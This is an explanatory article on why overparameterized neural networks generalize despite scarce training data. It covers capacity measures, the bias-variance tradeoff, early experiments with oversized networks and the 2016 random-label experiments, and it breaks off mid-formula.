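# Overparameterization in deep learning when training data are scarce

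## What it means to have more parameters than examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Deep learning uses examples to set the parameters of many-layered networks automatically. A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than the data or the task seem to require. Many networks have enough parameters to reproduce any set of training answers, right or wrong. Classical statistics suggests that such models will predict badly on new data, yet they often predict well. This is most puzzling when training data are scarce, because the examples then leave most of the parameters undetermined.

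Take a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object. Each training example is an image together with a label, the correct answer. The network turns the image's pixel values into ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A loss function measures how far the scores lie from the labels, averaged over the training set. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. Starting from random parameter values, the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a short way downhill:

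w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of parameters, ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples (hence "stochastic" gradient descent), and training makes many passes, or epochs, through the dataset.

Training error is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples kept out of training. The generalization gap is test error minus training error. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image network that classified 100 percent of its training images correctly and 85.75 percent of new ones, a gap of 14.25 points. A model overfits when this gap is large, according to the chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

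*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reproduces an old example from numerical analysis that shows how bad overfitting can get. A high-degree polynomial that passes through evenly spaced points on the smooth hump 1/(1 + 25x²) has zero error at those points, but it can swing far away from the hump between them. Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation. An interpolating model also fits any labels that are wrong or random (label noise).

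The traditional remedy for overfitting is explicit regularization, which limits how closely the network fits the training data. Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, which pulls the parameters toward zero. Dropout disables randomly chosen units during training. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples, such as shifted or recolored images.

### Relative to the data, relative to the target

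"Overparameterized" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A network is overparameterized relative to the data if it has enough parameters to fit any labels on its training set. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, uses the word in roughly this sense, to mean having enough parameters to satisfy the constraints that the data impose. A network is overparameterized relative to the target if it has more parameters than it needs to represent the function it should learn. Collecting more examples can stop a network from being overparameterized relative to the data, but not relative to the target.

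A very small network might take a single number x and feed it to five hidden units. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose output is zero on one side of a threshold and changes linearly with x on the other. The network multiplies each output by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. Each unit has an input weight, a threshold and an output weight, so with the constant the network has 16 parameters. Its graph is made of straight segments with at most five bends.

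Suppose the target is a graph with one bend, flat and then rising, and there are 1,000 training examples. One hidden unit and four parameters would be enough to represent this target, so the network is well overparameterized relative to it. The network is not overparameterized relative to the data, because if the 1,000 labels were replaced with random numbers, no chain with five bends would pass through them all. It can fit all 1,000 true labels only because they lie on a graph the network can represent. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, make the same point about linear models, which can fit any number of examples if the labels are a linear function of the inputs.

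The five-unit network cannot represent a zigzag target with 100 bends, but it can fit six examples with any labels. The constant equals the leftmost label. One unit switches on at that point, with the slope needed to reach the second label. Another switches on at the second point and changes the slope to reach the third. The other three units continue this process from left to right to fit the last three labels.

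Zhang and colleagues use essentially this construction to prove that for any n examples with d input numbers each, some two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights fits any labels. The d weights project the inputs onto a line, and the network uses one threshold and one output weight for each example. For 50,000 color images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 2,352, so 102,352 weights are enough.

The puzzle about generalization arises in the data-poor regime, where a network has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, and the data alone do not determine the network. In the data-rich regime, training uses so many fresh examples that training error closely tracks error on new data, however large the network. A network in this regime may still be far bigger than its target requires, but the puzzle is then how training finds a good solution.

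### Parameters per example in four cases

The number of parameters per training example is a rough first measure of how overparameterized a network is. The network with the 14-point gap was a reduced version of Inception, an image-recognition design from Google. It has 1,649,402 parameters, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. That is about 33 parameters per image.

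Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) report in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* that the full-size Inception V3 has fewer than 25 million parameters. Published versions differ slightly, with 23.8 million parameters listed on a model card on the model-hosting site Hugging Face and 27,161,264 on PyTorch's documentation page *torchvision.models.inception v3*. The ImageNet training set has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, so the model has about 19 to 21 parameters per training image.

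Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, so nearly every token of the training text serves as a label for the text before it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best use of a fixed computing budget, and concluded that model size and number of tokens should grow in equal proportion. They trained their own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calculates this as 20 tokens per parameter. The earlier models GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter.

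When text is scarce, a language model can have more parameters than training tokens. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens, repeating the text for several epochs. The model had seven parameters per token, 140 times Chinchilla's ratio.

| Network and training set | Parameters | Examples | Parameters per example |
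|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 1,649,402 | 50,000 images | 33 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 23.8 to 27.2 million | 1,281,167 images | 19 to 21 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.05 |
| Kim and colleagues' largest model | 1.4 billion | 200 million tokens | 7 |

### Why the count is only a rough guide

These ratios count each image or token as one constraint on the parameters, which is often wrong. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, treat fitting as solving a system of equations in which each example contributes one equation per class score. CIFAR-10 then has 500,000 constraints, and the small Inception network has 3.3 parameters for each. ImageNet has 1.28 billion constraints, about 54 for every parameter of Inception V3. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling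 modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, used this way of counting to estimate that interpolating ImageNet might take about a billion parameters.

Yet Inception V3 reached 95.2 percent training accuracy on ImageNet when Zhang and colleagues trained it on random labels. The two findings are compatible because an equation fixes the exact value of a score, whereas a correct classification only requires the right score to be the largest. Ten constraints per image is therefore a fair count for matching ten target scores but probably too high for getting the class right.

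Data augmentation increases the number of examples. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and a 28-by-28 crop can sit in 25 positions, so random cropping turns 50,000 images into up to 1.25 million distinct inputs. This lowers the small Inception network's ratio of parameters to examples from 33 to 1.3. But 25 overlapping crops of one frog carry far less information than 25 photographs of different frogs, so the useful ratio is somewhere between 1.3 and 33.

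For text, the ratio of parameters to examples depends on what counts as an example. The usual theory assumes independent examples, but neighboring tokens in a document are far from independent. Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens in sequences of 4,096. If each sequence is one example, they had about 49,000 examples, with nearly 29,000 parameters for each. Chinchilla's training text, divided the same way, would make about 342 million examples, with about 205 parameters for each. Counting sequences overstates the shortage of data, since each sequence supplies thousands of predictions. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the ratio when switching from tokens to sequences moves Chinchilla's from below one to above one. Liu and colleagues also caution that very large models trained on very large datasets may look overparameterized early in training even though no exact fit exists.

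Pretraining makes the ratio of parameters to examples more misleading. Suppose a company takes a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, already trained on a large body of text, and trains it further on 1,000 labeled customer complaints. The model has 1.4 million parameters per label, but the earlier training has largely settled their values, so the labels have much less to determine than the ratio suggests.

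Finally, training may not find a perfect fit even when one exists. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained a network on a small sample and, each time it fitted every example, started afresh with a larger sample until it failed. They also checked that each run had settled at a minimum of the loss, to rule out failures caused by stopping too early. Standard training methods often failed at sample sizes well below the number of parameters. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, could fit more correctly labeled images than they had parameters, but far fewer when the labels were random. A network's capacity, or its ability to fit arbitrary labels, thus depends on its design and training method as well as its size.

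Some statisticians measure a network's complexity without counting its parameters. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip a few training labels from 0 to 1 or back, retrain, and record how far the predictions for those examples move. Summed over all n examples, the result would be n for a model whose predictions change to match every flipped label and zero for one whose predictions don't change at all. They note that effective complexity does not grow in proportion to the number of hidden units or layers. The most direct check here is to train the network on random labels and see whether it fits them.

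### Many perfect fits

One equation in two unknowns, such as a + b = 10, has a whole line of solutions. Similarly, Cooper (2018) showed in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that when a network has more parameters (m) than data points (n), the parameter settings that fit the data perfectly usually form a surface of dimension m − n. Even if CIFAR-10 imposes the full 500,000 constraints, by this kind of count the small Inception network still has more than 1.1 million independent directions in which its parameters could move without changing the fit.

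Some of that freedom has no effect on the function the network computes. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit, including its threshold, and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), the best-fitting solutions of highly overparameterized networks form connected surfaces rather than isolated points. Redundancies of this kind are part of the reason. Other parameter changes along these surfaces alter the function everywhere except at the training examples.

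Belkin and colleagues fitted two models to the same ten points, one with 40 random ReLU units and one with 4,000. Both curves pass through every point, but the larger model's curve is visibly smoother between them. On real images, models that fit the training data equally well can differ widely in test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a plain fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters, about as many as the small Inception network. Without explicit regularization, both networks classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, but test accuracy was 52.39 percent for the fully connected network and 85.75 percent for Inception.

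A network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalize badly, without any change to its design. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can make a linear model generalize badly by forcing it to fit random labels on the test data as well, and the same can be done to a network with enough spare capacity. Suppose the small Inception network is trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their true labels and the 10,000 test images with random ones. If it fits all 60,000, its training error on the original images is zero, but its test accuracy is about 10 percent, the level of guessing. On those 50,000 images, it gives the same answers as the version of the network that classifies 85.75 percent of new images correctly.

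## What theory predicted before 2016, and early evidence against it

A model that fits its training data perfectly can have almost any test accuracy, so a guarantee of good predictions has to rest on something else. From 1971 on, statistical learning theory based that guarantee on the range of models that training could choose from. If the range is narrow and there are many examples, a model that does well in training will very probably do well on new data. Networks with more parameters than examples had no such guarantee, and the usual teaching was that they would overfit. From the 1990s on, however, experimenters repeatedly found large networks that did not overfit.

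### Uniform convergence

If a model is fixed before the data are collected, its training error is an average over independent examples. With enough examples, that average comes close to the model's true error, which is its error rate over all possible cases. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained model, because it is chosen after the data are seen. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but that person's next guess still has only a 50 percent chance of being right. The training error of a model picked from a large collection can be misleadingly low for the same reason.

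In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when training error is close to true error for every model in a class at once. This property is uniform convergence. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, define it, a class H has the property if for any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, some number of examples is large enough that

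Pr[ |training error(h) − true error(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ

The examples may come from any distribution, as long as they are independent and the new cases come from the same distribution. The guarantee covers every model in the class, so it covers whichever one training produces.

The simplest bound of this kind is for a class with a finite number of models, |H|. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, gives it for m examples as

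true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

If a computer stores each of W parameters in 32 bits, the network has at most 2^(32W) settings, so ln|H| is about 22W and the square root is about √(11W/m). It falls below 100 percent only with more than 11 examples per parameter, and reaches 10 percent at about 1,100.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting settings overstates capacity, because many settings compute nearly the same function. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension depends instead on the labelings that a class can produce. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points between two labels, some model in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters:

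VCdim(H) = max{ m : models in H give some m points all 2^m labelings }

Straight lines in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle, since a line can separate any corner from the other two. They cannot shatter the corners of a square, because no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Every other set of four points has a similar obstacle, so the VC dimension of straight lines is three.

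Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class of two-way classifiers has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Writing d for the VC dimension, one form of the bound in Neal's account is

true error ≤ training error + √((8d ln(2em/d) + 8 ln(4/δ)) / m)

With δ = 0.05, d = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, the last term is 0.95. With a million examples it falls to 0.26, but raising d to 10,000 brings it back up to 0.71. For many networks the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which is why the parameter count came to be used as a measure of capacity. A network that can fit any binary labeling of its training set has a VC dimension of at least m, the number of training examples. At d = m the last term is about 3.7, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous.

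Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit coin flips on a given set of inputs. Let each σᵢ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each model output +1 or −1. Zhang and colleagues write the complexity on inputs x₁ to xₘ as

R̂ₘ(H) = E_σ [ sup_{h∈H} (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The supremum picks the model that agrees best with one sequence of flips, and the expectation averages over all sequences. A model that matches 60 percent of the flips scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A class with a single model averages zero, and a class that can match every sequence scores 1. Averaging over training sets as well gives Rₘ(H), and the corresponding bound is

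true error ≤ training error + Rₘ(H) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

This bound can be tighter than the VC bound because it depends on inputs that actually occur rather than on the worst possible set of points. It is uninformative for a network that can fit any labels, since the complexity is then 1 and the bound exceeds 100 percent.

### How many examples a network needs

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied VC theory to networks of linear threshold units, which output +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold. They proved that a network with N units and W weights, counting thresholds as weights, has a VC dimension of at most 2W log₂(eN). To be almost certain of an error rate below ε, it is enough to classify a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the training examples correctly, with

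m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

Conversely, they proved that for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, any learning method that uses fewer than about W/ε examples will sometimes fail on some distributions. Without the constants and logarithms, both results suggest m ≈ W/ε, or ten examples per weight for 90 percent accuracy. Bernard Widrow, an engineer and neural network pioneer, had already proposed that rule of thumb.

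A network with 100 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output unit has 3,200 weights into the hidden units, 32 into the output unit and 33 thresholds, so W = 3,265. For 90 percent accuracy, the rule of thumb gives 32,650 examples, while the theorem requires about 9.7 million. Baum and Haussler called their constants crude and expected the true values to be closer to 1.

The rule fails for the small Inception network. For its size and test error, W/ε is about 11.6 million images, but Zhang and colleagues trained it on only 50,000. The theorems concern threshold units, but even if they applied to Inception, this result would not contradict them. The first theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, so fewer may also be enough. The second shows that fewer can fail, but only on the worst distributions, and photographs may be much easier. Neal likewise notes that a high upper bound on the error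 is no evidence that the error is high. Yet people did use the bounds as forecasts. One textbook that Neal quotes recommends the VC bound as a guide to which of two models will generalize better, even where its absolute value is useless.

### The bias–variance tradeoff

A second argument against large models came from statistics. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, considered what happens when the same learning method trains on many different training sets D of the same size. Let f(x; D) be the resulting prediction at x, and g(x) the best possible prediction. The average squared error splits into two parts:

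E_D[(f(x; D) − g(x))²] = (E_D[f(x; D)] − g(x))² + E_D[(f(x; D) − E_D[f(x; D)])²]

The first part is the squared bias, the squared error of the average prediction. The second is the variance, or how much predictions scatter from one training set to another. If the best prediction is 10 and two training sets give predictions of 9 and 13, the average is 11, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4. They add up to 5, the average of the squared errors 1 and 9. Noise in the labels adds error that no model can avoid.

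A small network can represent only a few functions, so its bias is likely to be high. A large network can fit the random details of each training set, so Geman and colleagues expected its variance to be high: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." If bias falls and variance rises as a model grows, test error first falls and then rises in a U shape. Textbooks taught this curve as a general rule, with the best model at the bottom of the U.

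The equation does not imply a tradeoff, since bias and variance can fall together. Geman and colleagues found clear U-shaped curves for two methods other than neural networks, one of which predicts by averaging the k nearest training examples. Their results for neural networks were less clear. Neal later pointed out that in their graphs for handwritten digits, variance fell over roughly the last two-thirds of the range of network sizes. Geman and colleagues had noticed a dip in the largest networks and attributed it to training that had not converged, and perhaps to stopping it early. Physicists studying simple linear networks around 1990 had also seen test error peak and then fall again as the ratio of parameters to examples changed.

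### Large networks that did not overfit

In 1995, after refereeing papers for a neural network conference, the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterized networks do not overfit. Martin and Pittman had already reported in 1991 that limiting the capacity of networks that read hand-printed characters brought only marginal and inconsistent benefits.

In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) trained "student" networks on the outputs of a "teacher" network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights. The students had 10 to 50 hidden units (221 to 1,101 parameters) and trained for 500,000 updates without explicit regularization. With 2,000 training points, students with 40 hidden units had the lowest average test error over ten runs, although 10 units were enough to represent the teacher exactly.

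Those students had 881 parameters, so they were overparameterized relative to the target but not relative to the data. They also had the lowest training error. Zero training error was possible in principle, but no student of any size reached it. Lawrence and colleagues thought that extra units simply made training easier, and they expected the advantage to disappear if the 10-unit students could be trained to zero error.

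With only 200 training points, every student with 10 or more hidden units had more parameters than examples. Test error was high at every size, but it was lowest on average at 30 units (661 parameters). Students with 5 to 9 units did worse than those with 10, even though they had at most 199 parameters and so met the common rule that a network should have fewer parameters than examples.

The same researchers then trained networks to recognize ten people from five photographs each. The networks had between 7,810 and 18,210 weights for 50 training images. The largest network had the lowest error on 50 new photographs, and doubling the training time made little difference. But that network also had the lowest training error, so its advantage may again have come from easier training.

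In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000) first fitted models to 21 noisy points on a sine wave. A polynomial of degree 20 overfitted them, but a network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights, seven times as many weights as points, stayed close to the curve after 100,000 updates. They then trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven problems with 100 to 1,000 examples each, using early stopping, which halts training around the point where error on held-out data is lowest. Networks that were slightly too small did worse than networks that were far too large. The largest networks did worse than the best size on only three problems, and by so little that it took many runs to confirm the difference.

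To find out why, they trained an 800-unit network on NETtalk, a task of pronouncing English text, and compared its predictions during training with those of the best smaller networks. The large network's predictions were closest to those of the best 10-unit network at first, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one. Early stopping could therefore end a large network's training while it still behaved like a small one. This explains less about networks trained until they fit every example.

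The training method also affected overfitting. On a curve with one gentle and one wiggly stretch, large networks trained by ordinary gradient descent fitted both stretches well. Networks trained by conjugate gradient, a faster method, reached lower training error but overfitted the gentle stretch, and they typically had larger weights.

### The size of the weights

Large weights were already a suspect because of a theorem that Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, published in full in 1998. It applies to networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly between two fixed limits. Suppose the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. For a network with ℓ layers, n inputs and m training examples, the gap in Bartlett's bound is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

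(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) √(ln n / m)

where c is a constant. The number of hidden units does not appear, so with small weights even an infinitely wide network can have a guarantee. In place of ordinary training error, the bound uses the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right only by a narrow margin. A network with an infinite VC dimension may need huge weights to fit arbitrary labels by a wide margin, and a limit on A rules those weights out.

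The theorem supported weight decay and early stopping, both of which keep weights small. But the bound grows quickly with A. For two layers the exponent is 3, so doubling A multiplies the gap by 8, and offsetting that takes 64 times as many examples. For five layers the exponent is 15. Zhang and colleagues note that the result does not cover ReLU networks, though later norm-based bounds extended the approach to them. The theorem also does not explain why training without weight decay would find small weights.

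### Widening networks past zero training error

For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, without early stopping or any other explicit regularization. They used 50,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 40,000 from CIFAR-10, all shrunk to 100 pixels, and trained each network until it converged. A network with H hidden units had 110H weights.

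On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, and test error kept falling as networks grew wider. The usual theory predicted that the extra capacity would only raise test error, since wider networks could not fit the training data any better. The network with 32 units had 14 training images per weight. From 455 units on, the weights outnumbered the images, and test error still did not rise. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

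A wider network might still do better because it can represent the target more accurately. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced every label with that network's prediction. Any network at least that wide could then represent the target exactly. They trained on 2,000 of the relabeled images, few enough that a network with 19 hidden units has more weights than examples, and averaged five runs. Test error again kept falling as they widened the network beyond the point where training error reached zero, even when they made 5 percent of the labels random, which should have given the larger networks noise to overfit. Weight decay improved the results slightly, but wider networks were still better.

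Neyshabur and colleagues argued that most of the ways a large network can fit its training data perfectly would generalize very poorly, so training must favor simpler ones. They conjectured that this implicit bias limits some measure of complexity, perhaps the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). A wider network could then generalize better because it has more ways to fit the data with a small norm.

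They supported the idea with a theorem about weight decay. Suppose a hidden ReLU has input weights u and output weight v. Rescaling u and v can change the penalty ½(‖u‖² + v²) without changing the function, and the smallest penalty it can reach is ‖u‖·|v|. Weight decay therefore amounts to penalizing the sum of these products over all hidden units. Under that penalty, once a single-output network has more hidden units than training examples, its best solution is as good as that of an infinitely wide network, so the penalty limits complexity rather than the number of units.

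However, the theorem assumes an explicit penalty, and the experiments had found the effect without one. The effect also did not depend on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, since conjugate gradient on the full training set gave almost identical results. Neyshabur and colleagues had not measured the norms of their networks or shown that training keeps them small, and they wrote that they did not know what the hidden measure of complexity was.

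## The random-label experiments of 2016

Neyshabur and colleagues had used shrunken images and networks with one hidden layer, and had not tested how much a modern network could memorize. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals tested this by training standard image networks on random labels. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, with the same designs and training settings that give good predictions when the labels are true. Their paper won one of three best-paper awards at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations.

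The method adapts the randomization test from statistics. The experimenter trains a network on the true data, then trains the same architecture on a copy with random labels. The labels in the copy are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. Anything that stays the same in both runs, such as the number of parameters, cannot explain why one run generalizes and the other does not.

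### Six versions of the data

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues compared six versions of the training set:

- true labels: the original data;
- partly corrupted labels: each image has a probability p of getting a class drawn at random;
- random labels: every image gets a class drawn at random;
- shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixel positions applies to all training and test images;
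- random pixels: each image has its own random rearrangement;
- Gaussian noise: random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original images replace the pixels.

At p = 0.5, only about 45 percent of the labels are wrong, because a class drawn at random from ten is correct a tenth of the time. Shuffling the pixels breaks up the edges and shapes that convolutional filters detect, but every image is shuffled the same way, so a consistent pattern remains. Random pixels preserve little more than each image's mix of colors, and Gaussian noise preserves nothing that could predict the label. Each image kept the same random label throughout training.

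The networks were the small Inception, a small version of AlexNet (the design that won the 2012 ImageNet competition), and two fully connected networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 ReLUs and the other with three. A second version of Inception omitted batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer using averages over the current batch. Zhang and colleagues trained all of them by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds 90 percent of the previous update to each new one. The initial step size was 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and it shrank by 5 percent per epoch. They kept these settings when they switched to random labels, and turned off weight decay, dropout and data augmentation for the main comparison.

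### Memorizing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Without explicit regularization, the CIFAR-10 results were as follows, in percent:

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
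| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Test accuracy on random labels was about 10 percent, the level expected from guessing. Changing only the labels widened Inception's generalization gap from 14.25 to 90.22 percentage points.

Memorizing was also surprisingly quick. The loss took longer to start falling on random labels than on true ones, but then it fell fast. Belkin, Ma and Mandal put the total for random labels at about three times as many epochs as for true ones in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018). Inception also reached zero training error on random pixels and Gaussian noise, and it started to fit them sooner than it did random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images are further apart than natural photographs. Two pictures of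 frogs look alike, so it may be harder for the network to give them unrelated labels.

The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of label corruption. Test error rose steadily as corruption increased and reached 90 percent only as the labels became completely random. The networks therefore learned what they could from the correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones.

ImageNet was a harder test, with far more images and 1,000 classes instead of ten. Inception V3 fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels, or about 1.22 million images, and its test accuracy was 0.11 percent. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the settings for random labels and thought that doing so would probably allow a perfect fit.

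### What the regularizers contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether explicit regularization explains why these networks generalize even though they can memorize their training sets. They trained Inception on CIFAR-10 with and without regularizers. Test accuracy was 89.05 percent with random crops and weight decay, and 85.75 percent with neither. The crops accounted for nearly all of the difference, since accuracy was 89.31 percent with crops alone and 86.03 percent with weight decay alone.

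The effect was larger on ImageNet:

| Regularizers on Inception V3 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Data augmentation only | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| Weight decay only | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| None | 99.53% | 59.80% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. Removing it lowers accuracy by 18 points, which nearly doubles the error rate from 22 to 40 percent. But guessing would give only 0.1 percent accuracy, so the network keeps most of its ability without regularization. Data augmentation alone recovers 13 of the 18 points, but besides restraining the fit, it adds information, such as the fact that a shifted photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

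Early stopping might have helped the unregularized ImageNet network, whose test accuracy peaked at 63.16 percent during training before falling to 59.80 percent. The peak is somewhat optimistic because it was selected using test accuracy. Early stopping showed no sign of helping on CIFAR-10. Batch normalization raised the small Inception's test accuracy by three to four percentage points.

Regularizers also did little to prevent memorization. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay at its usual strength, Inception and the three-layer fully connected network still fitted all the random labels, and the one-layer network fitted 99.21 percent. Inception fitted 99.93 percent with random crops and 99.28 percent with random flips and rotations, though those two runs needed more epochs and a slower decay, apparently of the step size. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 87.81 percent of random labels with weight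 decay and 91.18 percent with weight decay and dropout. Adding a second regularizer should not make memorizing easier, so the difference is probably due partly to chance variation between training runs.

AlexNet was the exception, failing to converge on random labels with weight decay although it had fitted 99.82 percent of them without it. So an ordinary regularizer can sometimes prevent a network from memorizing, at least under fixed training settings. But on true labels the same weight decay raised AlexNet's test accuracy only from 76.07 to 77.36 percent, so it was not the main reason that AlexNet generalized.

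### Why Rademacher complexity comes out near 1

Rademacher complexity is the average score of the best-matching model in a class when the labels are coin flips, so a random-label experiment comes close to measuring it. Suppose there are two classes, and each training label σᵢ is +1 or −1 by a coin flip. If training finds a network h with h(xᵢ) = σᵢ for every image, its score is

(1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) = (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ² = 1

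No model can score higher, so 1 is the maximum for this sequence of flips. One successful run covers only one sequence, but nothing distinguishes that sequence from the others. If training succeeds on nearly every sequence, the average maximum is also close to 1.

That makes the generalization bound vacuous. A better constant would not help, because the complexity depends on the images and the class of models but not on the true labels, so it is the same for the Inception network with a gap of 14 points and the one with a gap of 90. Any valid bound based only on this complexity and the number of examples must be at least 90 points, so it cannot explain why the other gap is only 14.

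CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so Zhang and colleagues had to rely on related two-class problems. Their later version, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), applies the same measure to the loss on each example. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a network that can fit any labels can be wrong wherever the flip is +1 and right wherever it is −1. Its score is then the share of +1 flips, about one half, which is the highest this loss allows. The corresponding bound adds twice the complexity, again about 1, to the training error.

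The VC dimension has a similar problem. A class shatters the training images only if it can produce every possible labeling, and no experiment could try them all. But if a network fits every random labeling tried, it can probably produce the great majority of possible labelings.

### Why uniform stability cannot explain the difference

Another approach looks at the training method instead of the range of models. Hardt and Recht had taken it a year earlier with Yoram Singer. In *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015), a training method A is ε-uniformly stable if, for all training sets S and S′ that differ in at most one example,

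sup_z E_A[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z) ] ≤ ε

Here f(A(S); z) is the loss on example z after training on S, and E_A averages over the method's random choices. Hardt and colleagues show that the expected generalization gap is then at most ε. This is because a training example and a new example come from the same source and differ only in that training used one of them, and replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most ε.

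The definition covers the worst possible pair of training sets, so it does not depend on the true labels. Suppose a method fits every training set perfectly. Let S include a photograph labeled "frog", and let S′ be identical except that the photograph is labeled "truck". The network predicts "frog" after training on S and "truck" after training on S′. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the loss on the photograph with the label "frog" changes from 0 to 1. So ε is 1, and the guarantee is vacuous even for training sets whose labels are all true. Networks that can memorize 50,000 random labels come close to fitting every training set perfectly.

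Hardt and colleagues had proved that stochastic gradient descent is stable if training is short. For a loss between 0 and 1, n examples and T steps with step sizes of at most c/t at step t, their bound for networks is roughly

ε ≲ T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1)) / n

where β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and the expression leaves out constant factors. With βc = 1 the bound grows like √T/n. When βc is large it grows almost like T/n, which reaches 1 after about one pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues call this analysis pessimistic because it allows so few passes. Their results indicate why it has to be: after many passes, training really does become sensitive to single labels.

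*Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2017) uses a weaker notion of stability, which averages over training sets drawn from the actual source of data instead of taking the worst case. The value of ε can then differ between true and random labels. The paper's bounds depend on the loss and its curvature at the starting point of training, and were tighter than the worst-case bound in its experiments. But the analysis covers at most one pass through the data, and the networks in the random-label experiments trained for many passes.

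### A network that fits any n points

The experiments concern particular networks and datasets, but the theorem of Zhang and colleagues that 2n + d weights are enough to fit any n distinct inputs holds in general. The two-layer ReLU network in their proof computes

c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·z − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n

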